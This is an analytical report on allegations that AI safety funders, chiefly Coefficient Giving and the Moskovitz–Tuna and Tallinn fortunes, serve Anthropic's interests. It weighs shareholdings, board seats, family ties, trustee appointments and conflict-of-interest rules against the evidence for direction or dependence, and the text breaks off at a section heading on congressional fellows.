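# Do AI safety funders serve particular AI companies? The charges and the evidence

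## The funders, the companies and what is alleged

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, including causing human extinction. Some people in the field work at AI companies. Many others work at nonprofits, universities and think tanks, where a handful of very rich donors pay for much of the work. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Since 2023, journalists, rival firms and US officials have charged that this money serves particular AI companies, above all Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

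Critics tend to combine claims about shareholdings, grants, shared beliefs and a corporate plan into a single charge, though some of it is documented and some is guesswork. Bass (2026), in a post on X calling for a congressional investigation, wrote that Anthropic had built "a regulatory capture machine that cannot be turned off". By this account, a fortune in Anthropic stock funds both the groups that warn about AI and the groups that would inspect it, so they all depend on the company's success.

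### How the money moves

Dustin Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and later the software company Asana. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, started a foundation, Good Ventures, in 2011, and have given away more than $5 billion through it, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Good Ventures has no staff. Coefficient Giving finds and vets its grants. Coefficient Giving began as a joint project with the charity evaluator GiveWell and became independent of it in 2017, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*.

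A grant typically starts with a Coefficient employee who investigates an organisation and recommends a sum. The money can come from any of several legal bodies listed in Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*: Good Ventures itself, a public charity, donor-advised funds (charitable accounts whose holders suggest where the money goes), and an "action fund", which US law allows to lobby more freely than a charity. Tuna chairs the board of the company that employs the grantmakers, and Moskovitz sits on it. The couple, who are the main source of the money, therefore also help govern the people who advise on spending it. Other donors use the same staff, including a private donor, unnamed in Coefficient Giving's *Custom grant portfolios*, who picks AI safety grants one at a time.

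*Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) puts the organisation's giving to date at $7 billion, most of it from Moskovitz and Tuna, and its expected giving for 2026 at $2 billion. The organisation directed over $1 billion in 2025, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

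AI's share of Coefficient Giving's spending is hard to pin down. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (recruiting and training people), with more than $1 billion expected for 2026. Compared with the totals, these figures suggest a share of about a third in 2025 and about half in 2026. But a commitment can cover several years. Coefficient's grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical lab, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. So half is probably too high as a share of the money paid out in 2026. Coefficient also doesn't give a separate figure there for policy work, the spending that critics object to most.

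Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new research organisation. Its largest grant of any kind was $212 million of Good Ventures money for a malaria net campaign in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (Coefficient Giving, 2026). A funder that cared only about an AI company's share price would have little reason to buy bed nets, but this grant doesn't explain why Coefficient makes its AI grants.

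Another large donor is Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype. He finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave about $35 million in 2025, most of it for work on AI. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and steered roughly $60 million that year. This report uses "safety funding network" to mean all these donors and grantmakers and the groups they fund. The term describes who pays whom and does not imply that they act together.

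Much more money may be coming from the AI companies' own people. Anthropic's seven founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, which *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) valued at $112 billion at the price of the company's stock market debut in November 2026. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund and says it will not use them for lobbying or political giving, according to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026). Smith expects Coefficient to be one of the two main channels for the new AI fortunes. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation."

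Most of this money is still only promised, because many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. The prospect of it can still change how funders and nonprofits behave now. Coefficient says it is expanding its grantees partly so that they will be ready to use the new money, and a nonprofit that hopes for gifts from Anthropic's staff has a reason to stay on good terms with them before any gift arrives.

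### Effective altruism and the two companies

Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement whose members try to do the most good they can per dollar or per hour of work. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traced it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. The step from global health to AI follows from how EA donors choose causes. Coefficient looks for problems that are important, neglected by others and tractable. In 2015, when it began funding AI safety, very few philanthropists took the subject seriously, and the possible stakes were enormous. On this reasoning, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving eight billion people is worth, on average, eight million lives. Critics reject the calculation because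 the probability is a guess.

Many people who accepted the argument went to work on safety at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, while others joined nonprofits or became grantmakers. As a result, former colleagues work throughout the field. By September 2026, the Pentagon was posting the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism".

OpenAI, founded in 2015, makes ChatGPT. A nonprofit foundation appoints its board and owns 26% of it, a stake that Olson says was worth about $130 billion in October 2026. Seven OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, left and founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Nolan (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that most early employees came from the AI safety community and many from EA. Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees, and its market value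 was about $1.76 trillion after its first day of trading.

Anthropic says it wants a "race to the top", in which its careful development of AI and its commercial success push rivals to compete on safety. This complicates the dispute, because a funder who believes the theory could openly want Anthropic to prosper for safety reasons alone. Plenty of people in the field don't believe it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic "is the most likely company to get everyone killed".

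### What the charge contains

Politico published an early and fairly complete version of the accusation in October 2023, in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. It contains four claims, any one of which could be true even if the other three are false.

The simplest charge is that the funders profit if a company does well. Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, quotes a New York Times report that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not personally gain from selling it. If so, a rising share price does not make the couple richer, but it can still increase the money they have for grants. Coefficient has since tried to avoid the same problem in its own investments. According to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from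 its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), Coefficient will give that charity any equity it receives from for-profit AI and biosecurity companies, so that by default neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures keeps a financial interest in them. The pledge applies to future equity and is separate from the couple's older Anthropic stake.

A much stronger claim is that a company, or a funder acting for it, directs the groups by telling them what to say or do, or by agreeing it with them. Coefficient does shape the field. It helps found organisations that it thinks should exist, and it urges its favourite grantees to draw up bigger plans. In his 2025 letter Berger warned his staff against slotting grantees into a Coefficient vision "almost like subcontractors", which suggests that he thinks the temptation is real. But a funder can get most of what it wants without instructing anybody, by paying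 people who already agree with it. Critics may fairly object to that influence, but it helps grantees reach more people with what they would have said anyway.

Another charge is that the rules the groups ask for could amount to regulatory capture, in which a company or an industry bends regulation to its own benefit, for example through rules that burden its rivals more than itself. In 2023 the argument was about licences for building advanced AI. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that only some companies could cope with a licensing regime, which would entrench them. Fixed costs take a larger share of a small company's revenue. A safety audit that costs $2 million a year takes 20% of the revenue of a start-up that earns $10 million, but 0.01% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion. Makers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download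 and run, also cannot monitor or withdraw a copy once it is released, so a rule that requires either could shut them out whatever their size.

Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, argued the opposite. He said rules aimed at the most capable models would put costs on companies with vast resources and spare start-ups, which build less dangerous systems. Other experts disputed this, and Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". A rule works as Levine described if it has a high threshold for computing power or revenue, and as Raji feared if it doesn't, so the text of each bill matters more than its supporters' motives.

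The remaining claim, which doesn't depend on ties to any company, is that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, argued that Congress gives technology so little attention that it may act only once. A spokesman for RAND, a think tank with Open Philanthropy grants, replied that analysts can study both kinds of risk at the same time. They can, but Venkatasubramanian was worried about legislators, and it is hard to tell what bills they would have written if they had not been distracted. Work on existing harms does have funding. The MacArthur Foundation is among the backers of Humanity AI, a $500 million effort for what it calls a people-centered future for AI.

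### Four questions to put to each case

The cases from 2022 to 2026 differ a good deal, so it helps to ask the same things of each.

| Question | What would justify a yes |
| --- | --- |
| Is there a tie? | A recorded link between a funder, a group and a company: shares, a grant, a job, a board seat, a marriage |
| Is there dependence? | The group needs money whose amount rises and falls with the company's fortunes |
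| Is there evidence of direction? | Signs that a funder or company told the group what to say or do, or agreed it with the group |
| Did the company gain? | An outcome that left it better placed against its rivals than it would otherwise have been |

Dependence is the charge that people most often skip or assume to be true. The Next Web argued in September 2026 that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies is turning into "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", meaning that the budgets of the people who check these companies rise with the companies' value. Chen (2026), writing from inside the field in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, raised the same issue and suspected that Tallinn and Moskovitz are "pretty leveraged into AI". One commenter on Chen's questions thought a crash might not matter as much, since safety funding would also be worth less if AI had stalled. Both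 arguments concern the AI industry as a whole. Dependence on Anthropic in particular would require a funder whose wealth is largely in that one company and a group with few other donors.

An invented case shows how much the answers can differ. A foundation has $300 million, including $100 million in shares of an AI company. It gives $2 million a year to a think tank with a budget of $3 million. The think tank and the company both endorse a bill that would require safety tests.

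There is plainly a tie, and some dependence. If the shares lost half their value, the foundation would lose a sixth of its assets. If it then cut every grant in proportion, the think tank would lose about $330,000, or 11% of its budget, which would hurt but not close it.

It is still unclear whether anyone directed the endorsement. The think tank's director may have proposed the same tests in print before the company existed. A foundation officer may have phoned to ask for the endorsement as a favour to the company. Or the director, without being asked, may have dropped a paragraph criticising the company because the grant was up for renewal. The public record would show the same shares, grant and endorsement in all three cases. In the third, the money would have distorted the work, but an investigator would find no instruction because none was given.

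The endorsement also does not show whether the company gained. If its main rivals already run the tests, the bill may not have changed its position relative to them.

### Shared belief and hidden coordination

People who share a belief about a danger will use the same vocabulary, hire one another, cite the same research and speak up at the same moments, as will people carrying out a plan. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly resigned over the risks of AI. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, noted that Coxon had belonged to the effective altruism community before he joined either OpenAI or Anthropic, and concluded that the resignation was part of an orchestrated media strategy. Coxon's history is equally consistent with a campaign and with a man who had worried about AI for years, took a job in the industry and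 then left it. Goertzel granted that the fear seemed heartfelt.

Bass went further and counted Coxon as a product of the network that serves Anthropic, even though Coxon was attacking Anthropic. If praising the company and attacking it both count as serving it, the theory no longer rules anything out.

Evidence helps distinguish two explanations only if it is more likely under one than under the other. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 90% of groups directed by a company would endorse its favoured bill, and that 80% of groups that merely share its beliefs would do so too. An endorsement then multiplies the odds of direction by 9/8, or about 1.1, which barely changes them. A long list of shared friends is weak evidence of direction for the same reason. Now suppose that a message in which the company dictates the group's position comes to light in 30% of directed cases, and that something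 resembling one turns up in 1% of innocent cases. Finding such a message multiplies the odds of direction by 30. Failing to find one is weak evidence of innocence, because most directed groups would have left no public trace, and it only cuts the odds to about 0.7 of what they were (0.70 divided by 0.99).

Messages are the best evidence, and they become public mainly through leaks, lawsuits and records requests. Grant agreements are the next best. A condition that the group support a named bill, or not criticise a named company, would be written direction from the funder. A grant for general running costs formally leaves the group freer, and outsiders can learn less from it.

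Where neither is available, the most useful evidence is how the groups respond when a company's interests conflict with its principles. If the company turns against a kind of rule it used to favour, and the groups whose donors hold its shares do the same, shared belief becomes a poor explanation for their agreement. If the groups keep their position and criticise the company, they are probably not acting under direction. Timing matters a great deal, because new facts can lead the company and the groups to change their minds at once.

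Statements against a funder's own interest are also evidence, and they are stronger evidence the more the funder stands to lose by making them. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Moskovitz said that Anthropic "and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing", in the New York Times report that Jacobine quotes. Someone who only wanted the share price to rise would be unlikely to say that on that day. But making a statement requires little sacrifice, and a slowdown that bound every company equally would leave Anthropic near the front. A large grant to a group that campaigns against Anthropic would be stronger evidence.

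## The shares, board seats and family ties that link funders to Anthropic

Much of Anthropic's early money came from people who were also paying for AI safety work. In May 2021 Jaan Tallinn led the company's $124 million funding round, which Dustin Moskovitz joined. The next year FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange founded by Sam Bankman-Fried, invested $500 million. Bankman-Fried was then a leading EA donor. Several of the ties from those years have ended, though critics often list them all as current.

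| Tie | Began | Latest known position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tallinn's shares | 2021 | A June 2026 news report counted him among the investors who would gain from a stock market listing |
| Moskovitz and Tuna's shares | 2021 | In an unnamed nonprofit since early 2025 |
| FTX's shares | 2022 | FTX's bankruptcy estate sold them in 2024 |
| Anthropic board seat of Luke Muehlhauser, an Open Philanthropy grantmaker | By 2023 | Over by October 2026 |
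| Marriage of Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of Open Philanthropy, to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei | 2017 | Continuing |
| Karnofsky's job at Anthropic | January 2025 | Anthropic confirmed it in February 2025 |
| People from EA and grant-funded groups as Anthropic trustees | 2023 | Recent appointees come mostly from elsewhere |

### Shares bought for the sake of safety

Moskovitz told Politico for *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that his investment came from "the exact same place as our non-profit work", and he pledged to put any returns back into that work. The shares also brought him access to the company as a board observer, who attends directors' meetings but cannot vote, according to the New York Times report that Jacobine quotes. Buying part of a company and watching it closely makes sense for someone who wants a careful company at the frontier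 of AI. But Open Philanthropy was spending his money at the same time on advice to government about how to regulate such companies, and outsiders had no way to separate the two purposes.

The pledge answers the accusation of personal greed fairly well. It doesn't address dependence, and arguably creates some, because grantees have a stake in the profit if all of it goes into grants. The couple's later transfer of the shares to a nonprofit is a firmer commitment than a promise to give away future gains, because a nonprofit cannot legally hand its assets back to its donors as profit.

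Tallinn's position is simpler and gets less attention. He owns shares in Anthropic and finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*, from June 2026, still named him among the early investors who stood to gain. Critics probably focus on Moskovitz because he gives so much more, but Tallinn is at least as good an example of a plain financial tie between a living donor and the company.

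FTX no longer has a stake in Anthropic. The exchange collapsed in November 2022, and its bankruptcy estate sold the shares in 2024 to repay customers. None of the gain went to safety groups. *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) gives the price as $884 million, but court filings show that this sum bought about two-thirds of the shares and that the estate sold the rest a few months later for about $450 million.

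The collapse also showed that AI safety groups can suffer when a donor's main asset crashes. Bankman-Fried's charitable fund had promised grants to many AI safety projects, and much of that money disappeared with his fortune that November. The trouble came from his exchange, and Anthropic had nothing to do with it.

### The grantmaker on the board

In October 2023, one of the four members of Anthropic's board was Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance and policy. He therefore helped oversee an AI company while choosing which groups to fund to work out how governments should treat AI companies.

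Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, replied that Muehlhauser "holds no financial interest" in Anthropic, which means a rising valuation would not have made him richer. But a director has a legal duty of loyalty to the company whether or not he owns any of it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. They still owe Anthropic a duty of loyalty, and a policy grantmaker would normally want to be free of one.

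The seat also gave the funder influence over Anthropic. A director can question the chief executive, see confidential plans and vote against them. If Muehlhauser used the position to press for slower releases or more testing, the tie made Anthropic serve Open Philanthropy's aims. Nothing public about this seat settles whether the company influenced the funder or the funder influenced the company, though critics tend to assume that a shared board member gives the company influence over the funder.

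Muehlhauser has since left the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists the directors as of October 2026, and neither he nor anyone else from Coefficient Giving is among them.

### Karnofsky and the Amodeis

Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy with Moskovitz and Tuna and was its chief executive. By October 2023 he had become its director of AI strategy. His wife is Daniela Amodei, whose brother Dario is now Anthropic's chief executive. Karnofsky and Dario were housemates before either organization existed in its present form. Mathews and Goldman add that Daniela also lived with them while she and Karnofsky were engaged.

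In January 2025 Karnofsky joined Anthropic as a "member of technical staff", reporting to Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer. He works on the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling the risks of more powerful models. Anthropic did not announce the hire, but confirmed it after Karnofsky updated his LinkedIn profile and reporters asked.

Karnofsky's years at Open Philanthropy matter more to the charge than his much-discussed later job at Anthropic. At Open Philanthropy he helped set the strategy of the field's largest funder while his wife held a founder's shares in Anthropic, one of the companies that the strategy concerned. Once he worked for Anthropic, his interest in the company was obvious and he was no longer in charge of anyone's AI grants.

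The founders' shares are worth far more than most accounts of the ties suggest. The seven founders have pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price, which implies a total of $140 billion. Dario Amodei has described the split as roughly equal, which would give each founder about $20 billion, more than twice the highest estimate of the Moskovitz and Tuna holding. The pledge would send about $16 billion of each founder's shares to charity, though Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, stresses that the founders can withdraw it. In 2023 all these shares were worth a small fraction of their value at the offering price, and few people expected Anthropic to become a trillion-dollar company.

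Karnofsky disclosed the connection in his 2023 essays on AI policy, which carried a notice that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest, through her, in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Such disclosure lets readers discount what he wrote about the companies. It is less useful for judging a grant strategy, because the public rarely sees which proposals a funder rejected or who recused themselves from those decisions.

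### Trustees without shares

Anthropic has an unusual body above its board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust holds a special class of stock that lets its trustees choose and remove a majority of the directors but carries no right to profits. The trustees own no part of the company, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, describes them as "financially disinterested".

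The original trustees, whom Anthropic announced in 2023, came from a small world:

- Jason Matheny ran RAND, which had just received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy.
- Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy.
- Neil Buddy Shah had been a managing director of GiveWell, Open Philanthropy's former partner.
- Kanika Bahl led Evidence Action, a health charity that GiveWell had supported for years.
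- Zach Robinson ran an umbrella organisation for EA projects and later became head of the Centre for Effective Altruism.

Anthropic chose the first trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust and left them to appoint their successors, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). This is partly why the trust looked like a friendly panel. Later appointments have involved "consultation with Anthropic", according to the company's announcement of Richard Fontaine's appointment. Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, which has also received Open Philanthropy grants.

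Newer trustees have looked less like the founders' social circle, and the appointments of a central banker and an astrophysicist would be hard to reconcile with a theory about an EA clique. Anthropic announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, followed in July 2026, when Anthropic (2026) repeated that trustees "hold no equity in Anthropic". *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported another appointment in October.

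The Trust is a weak example of funders serving a company, because its formal power is meant to restrain Anthropic. A trustee who also runs a think tank could in principle go easy on the company in the think tank's research, and Matheny's two positions raised that worry until he left the Trust in December 2023. But he had no shares to protect, and trustees are better placed than most outsiders to oppose a chief executive.

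It is hard to find out whether they do so in practice because, as loops points out, the agreement that governs the Trust is not public. In October 2026 the Trust had the right to fill four of the board's seven seats but had left one empty. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three others, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, holding the deciding vote in a tie. The trustees could have gained a majority by appointing a fourth director.

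Ordinary shareholders have even less say. Since the public offering, a special share held by a company the seven founders set up has carried 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of directors not chosen by the Trust. A nonprofit with 0.8% of the shares would have at most about 0.4% of that vote. So the safety donors' shares do not give them control of the company, whatever the shares are worth.

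### The same people and OpenAI

In 2017, Open Philanthropy looked like an ally of OpenAI. It gave OpenAI $30 million that year. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cari Tuna on Why Her Organization Will Offer Free Advice* (2025) describes OpenAI at the time as a little-known nonprofit laboratory. Karnofsky took a seat on OpenAI's board and kept it until 2021. Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, had led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana, in 2016. Adam D'Angelo sat on the boards of both OpenAI and Asana as late as October 2023.

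Levine said the $30 million was a grant for safety work and bought no equity. Open Philanthropy therefore had no shares to profit from as OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in the world. Moskovitz later fell out with OpenAI's leaders as the company became more commercial. The network started with the OpenAI grant, which is evidence against the charge that it existed to enrich its donors' companies.

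The OpenAI grant helps the defence less than it first appears to, though. Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI in 2017. When Open Philanthropy announced the grant, it disclosed that he was one of its technical advisers and Karnofsky's housemate, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister. The Amodeis left in late 2020 to start a rival, and Karnofsky's time on OpenAI's board ended in 2021. A critic can say that the money and goodwill followed one group of friends from one company to the next. Defenders can reply that few people took the risk seriously in 2017, that these people knew each other for that reason, and that anyone funding the subject would have paid some of them. Both accounts fit the events. They differ on whether Open Philanthropy would have backed a company with the same safety record but different founders, which nobody can test.

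The personal ties also don't reliably show who would have gained from the network's policies at the time. When Politico first made the charge in 2023, it named both OpenAI and Anthropic as likely to benefit from licensing. Most accusations from 2026 leave OpenAI out or treat it as a victim. If the network had always aimed to help one company, observers would probably have agreed sooner on which one.

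### How large is the holding?

Bass makes the most specific financial claim. He says the Good Ventures Foundation is the nonprofit that holds Moskovitz and Tuna's Anthropic shares, and that the shares make up most of its portfolio. By his account, they were worth $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later. He uses these claims to argue that METR, a group that evaluates AI models, depends on Anthropic's success.

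No one has officially confirmed the details. Levine told the New York Times that the shares had gone to a nonprofit but declined to name it. The newspaper said only that the stake would be worth billions. Good Ventures, the couple's main foundation, is an obvious candidate, but Coefficient's grants flow through several legal entities and the couple could have used a different one.

The numbers are at least consistent. Anthropic was worth $60 billion in January 2025, so $500 million would have been about 0.83% of it. Fortune (2026) put the company's value at $965 billion in June 2026, which would make the same share worth about $8 billion. Bass's figure is close enough to suggest that he, or someone he relied on, scaled up the $500 million by the company's growth.

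That method overstates the result because a company issues new shares when it raises money, which reduces existing shareholders' percentages. If new shares had reduced everyone's percentage by a fifth over those months, the holding would have been worth $6.4 billion. The true amount also depends on whether the nonprofit sold any shares. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, later reported a market value of $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading. At that value, the same 0.83% would be worth $14.6 billion before any dilution.

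Tax returns could settle part of this, because a US private foundation must publish an annual return, Form 990-PF, that gives the value of its investments at the end of the year. If Good Ventures held the shares on December 31, 2025, its return for that year should reflect them. No return could confirm the $7.7 billion figure, however, because it is for mid-2026, and a foundation that reports by calendar year will not file for 2026 until 2027. If the shares went into a donor-advised fund, the public return would cover the whole charity that runs the fund without showing this account separately.

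Anthropic's prospectus is unlikely to provide the answer either. US rules require a company to name its directors, its top executives, anyone selling in the offering and holders of more than 5% of a class of voting shares. A 0.8% holding is far below that threshold. It is well established that a nonprofit connected to the couple received a stake now worth billions, but the nonprofit's name, the $500 million figure and the $7.7 billion figure all remain unconfirmed.

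### What a fall in the shares would do

Suppose Bass is right about everything. US law requires a private foundation to pay out roughly 5% of the value of its investments each year, which is about $385 million on $7.7 billion. If the shares lose half their value, the foundation's assets fall by $3.85 billion and its required payout by about $190 million a year.

That is more than the $168 million of AI safety commitments that Coefficient reported for 2024, but less than a tenth of the $2 billion it expects to direct in 2026. How much any AI safety group would lose depends on whether the couple spread the cut across everything they fund (including malaria nets and farm animals), protected AI funding, or made up the difference from elsewhere.

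The couple could probably afford to make it up. The 5% rule sets a minimum, and generous donors often exceed it. Politico put Moskovitz's net worth at nearly $19 billion in 2023. If he still has that much outside Anthropic, the shares would be about 29% of the combined $26.7 billion, and he and the foundation would lose about 14% of the total if the shares fell by half. Even if Bass is right that Anthropic stock dominates the foundation's portfolio, the claim could exaggerate the danger, because that portfolio is only part of the couple's wealth.

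A rise in the value of the shares has the opposite effect, and this is the stronger part of Bass's case. Going from $500 million to $7.7 billion would add $360 million to the amount the foundation must give away each year. Some of that money would go to causes the foundation already supports, so groups that warn about AI would benefit without anyone deciding to reward them. Coefficient's AI commitments did grow very fast over the same period, but fast progress in AI would have been reason enough for that, and Coefficient has also been raising money from other donors.

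This can only have gone so far, because the shares did not trade on any exchange before November 2026. A foundation could have sold some privately, but otherwise it had to meet the larger payout from its other investments. Much of the growth in grants up to then must have come from other donors, or from money the couple had before Anthropic was worth nearly this much.

### Reasons to want the shares to fall

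Bass's argument is about what shareholders want, and an Anthropic shareholder has good reason to dislike much of what the safety network asks for. Many of the network's members want governments to slow down the most advanced AI companies. A company that has to wait before training or selling its next model earns less, so its shares should be worth less.

The usual answer is that Anthropic could still gain if the rules hurt its rivals more. In a hypothetical market where Anthropic earns 25% of all profit, a strict slowdown that cut total profit by 30% would leave it worse off unless its share rose to almost 36%. It would have to take a large amount of business from competitors facing the same slowdown. A light rule, such as a duty to publish safety plans, might cut total profit by only 1%. Anthropic would then break even with a share slightly above 25%, and it could gain if it already publishes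 such plans and its rivals don't.

A self-interested shareholder would support light rules that fit Anthropic's existing practices and oppose a real slowdown. If the funded groups campaigned only for light rules, that would be some evidence for the critics, although people also choose modest bills because they can pass. Money spent campaigning for a pause is hard to explain as an investment strategy. Moskovitz has said that he and Tuna invested "to promote safety, not racing", and his public call for everyone at the frontier to slow down is consistent with that.

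A funder can also have mixed motives without noticing. Even if it believes in a slowdown, the value of its shares could affect a close decision between two proposals by making the one that would be awkward for Anthropic seem less well thought out.

### What the conflict-of-interest policy covers

*Conflict of Interest Policy* is a public summary of Coefficient Giving's rules for staff whose private interests might affect their judgement. Employees who investigate grants must keep a list of family members, partners, close friends, former employers, mentors and financial interests that could overlap with their work, and update it at least once a year. Coefficient's lawyers then recommend a remedy, which can be telling the other approvers, bringing in an independent reviewer or taking the employee off the grant. Staff must also disclose any gift worth more than $50 that they cannot politely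 refuse.

Under these rules, a grantmaker married to an AI executive would have to disclose the marriage. But the process starts from overlap with the employee's own grants, and Anthropic is not a grantee. A grant to a think tank that wants a law affecting Anthropic would overlap only indirectly. Under a general clause on "other conflicts", staff must report anything else that might matter, so a careful employee would probably mention the connection, but the summary leaves much of this to the employee's judgment.

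The summary also does not mention company boards. It discourages staff from joining nonprofit boards, because a director's duty of loyalty may clash with the job at Coefficient, but Muehlhauser's seat on a company board would have raised the same problem with far more money involved. The summary bans trading in the shares of companies on a restricted list but does not require staff to sell shares they already own. The internal policy may well be stricter.

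The summary does not address what the main donors own. It applies to "all Coefficient Giving team members", a phrase it does not define. This may include Tuna, who chairs the board, and Moskovitz, who sits on it. Even if it does, the definition of a conflict depends on "an individual's private interests". The couple's Anthropic shares have belonged to a nonprofit since early 2025, and because the couple can no longer profit personally from the shares, the definition does not cover them.

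The remaining conflict is institutional. A hospital that owns shares in a drug company has an interest in the drug's success even if none of its doctors does, and many universities and hospitals have separate rules for such cases. They might send a trial of the drug to an outside reviewer, or sell the shares. Coefficient has taken a similar step for the future by promising to pass on equity from its own AI and biosecurity investments to the Against Malaria Foundation. The summary contains no similar measure for the much larger Anthropic stake.

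One EA commentator has suggested a firewall between funders with Anthropic holdings and the people who choose grants. That would be difficult here because, according to Stanford PACS, Tuna and Moskovitz work closely with Coefficient, and it would be strange to ask donors to give away billions without knowing where the money went. It would be easier to name the nonprofit that holds the shares, publish their value once a year and say when it plans to sell. Grantees and their readers could then judge the conflict themselves.

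Alexander Berger's denial that Coefficient is the "Anthropic Foundation" was more general. He told Smith that he didn't think Coefficient had the same personal stakes as others in the dispute between Anthropic and OpenAI. He added that Coefficient exchanges notes with OpenAI's foundation, which had hired one of his senior colleagues, and that the two have several interests in common. This is a fair description of an organisation that spends heavily on malaria and talks to both sides. Berger didn't mention the shares, but Smith didn't ask about them. Smith also called Coefficient a favourite of Anthropic's executives, so more of its money may come from the company's people in future.

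### How candid has Anthropic been?

Anthropic has often been reluctant to discuss these connections. Its spokespeople declined to comment on the record when Politico asked about Open Philanthropy in 2023. The argument over the connections became heated in 2025, after Daniela Amodei told Wired that she was "not the expert on effective altruism" and that her impression was that it was "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, an early employee, said in the same article that she had met effective altruists at Anthropic but that effective altruism was not a theme of the company.

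Many people in the EA movement found this absurd. They pointed out that Daniela Amodei's husband had co-founded one of the movement's largest funders, that her brother was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge and that Askell was the 67th. Some also found the couple's 2017 wedding website, which described them both as excited about effective altruism. Others thought quoting a wedding website was unfair, and worried that such scrutiny would discourage good people from taking leadership jobs.

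The complaint about candour is justified, because a reader who knew only those quotations would get a false idea of where Anthropic's early staff and money came from. Amodei may still be sincere in saying that she doesn't use the label, since people can stop identifying with a movement. One Anthropic employee who joined the argument said that he was an effective altruist himself, that the company was far more EA in character than almost any other large firm, and that the quotations were misleading on their own. He also thought that anyone can look bad when a journalist picks out their worst sentences.

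Anthropic's evasive answers about EA are only slight evidence that it directs anyone, because a company would play down an unpopular association whether or not it had a secret arrangement with its donors. By 2025, a link to EA was bad for a company's reputation. Bankman-Fried was in prison, and many people in Silicon Valley blamed the movement for the failed attempt to remove Altman from OpenAI in 2023. The evasive answers are still a reason to check what Anthropic says about its history.

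Some critics make the opposite mistake and apply the EA label too broadly. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, writes that the company's newly rich employees include open effective altruists, some who are "hiding in plain sight" and some who are "at least EA-curious". Almost anyone who has worked on AI safety would fit into one of those groups, including people who regard Anthropic as a force for good and people who want it shut down. The same Anthropic employee noted that much of the fiercest opposition to the company also comes from effective altruists.

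## Congressional fellows and RAND research paid for by Open Philanthropy

Shares and board seats matter to the public mainly if the funders' money also reaches the people who write the rules. In a series of articles from October to December 2023, Politico reporter Brendan Bordelon argued that it did. He traced Open Philanthropy's grants to a fellowship that placed people in Senate offices and federal agencies, and to the think tank RAND. Most of the ties he described are on record, but it is much harder to show that they helped Anthropic.

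### How a fellow reaches a Senate office

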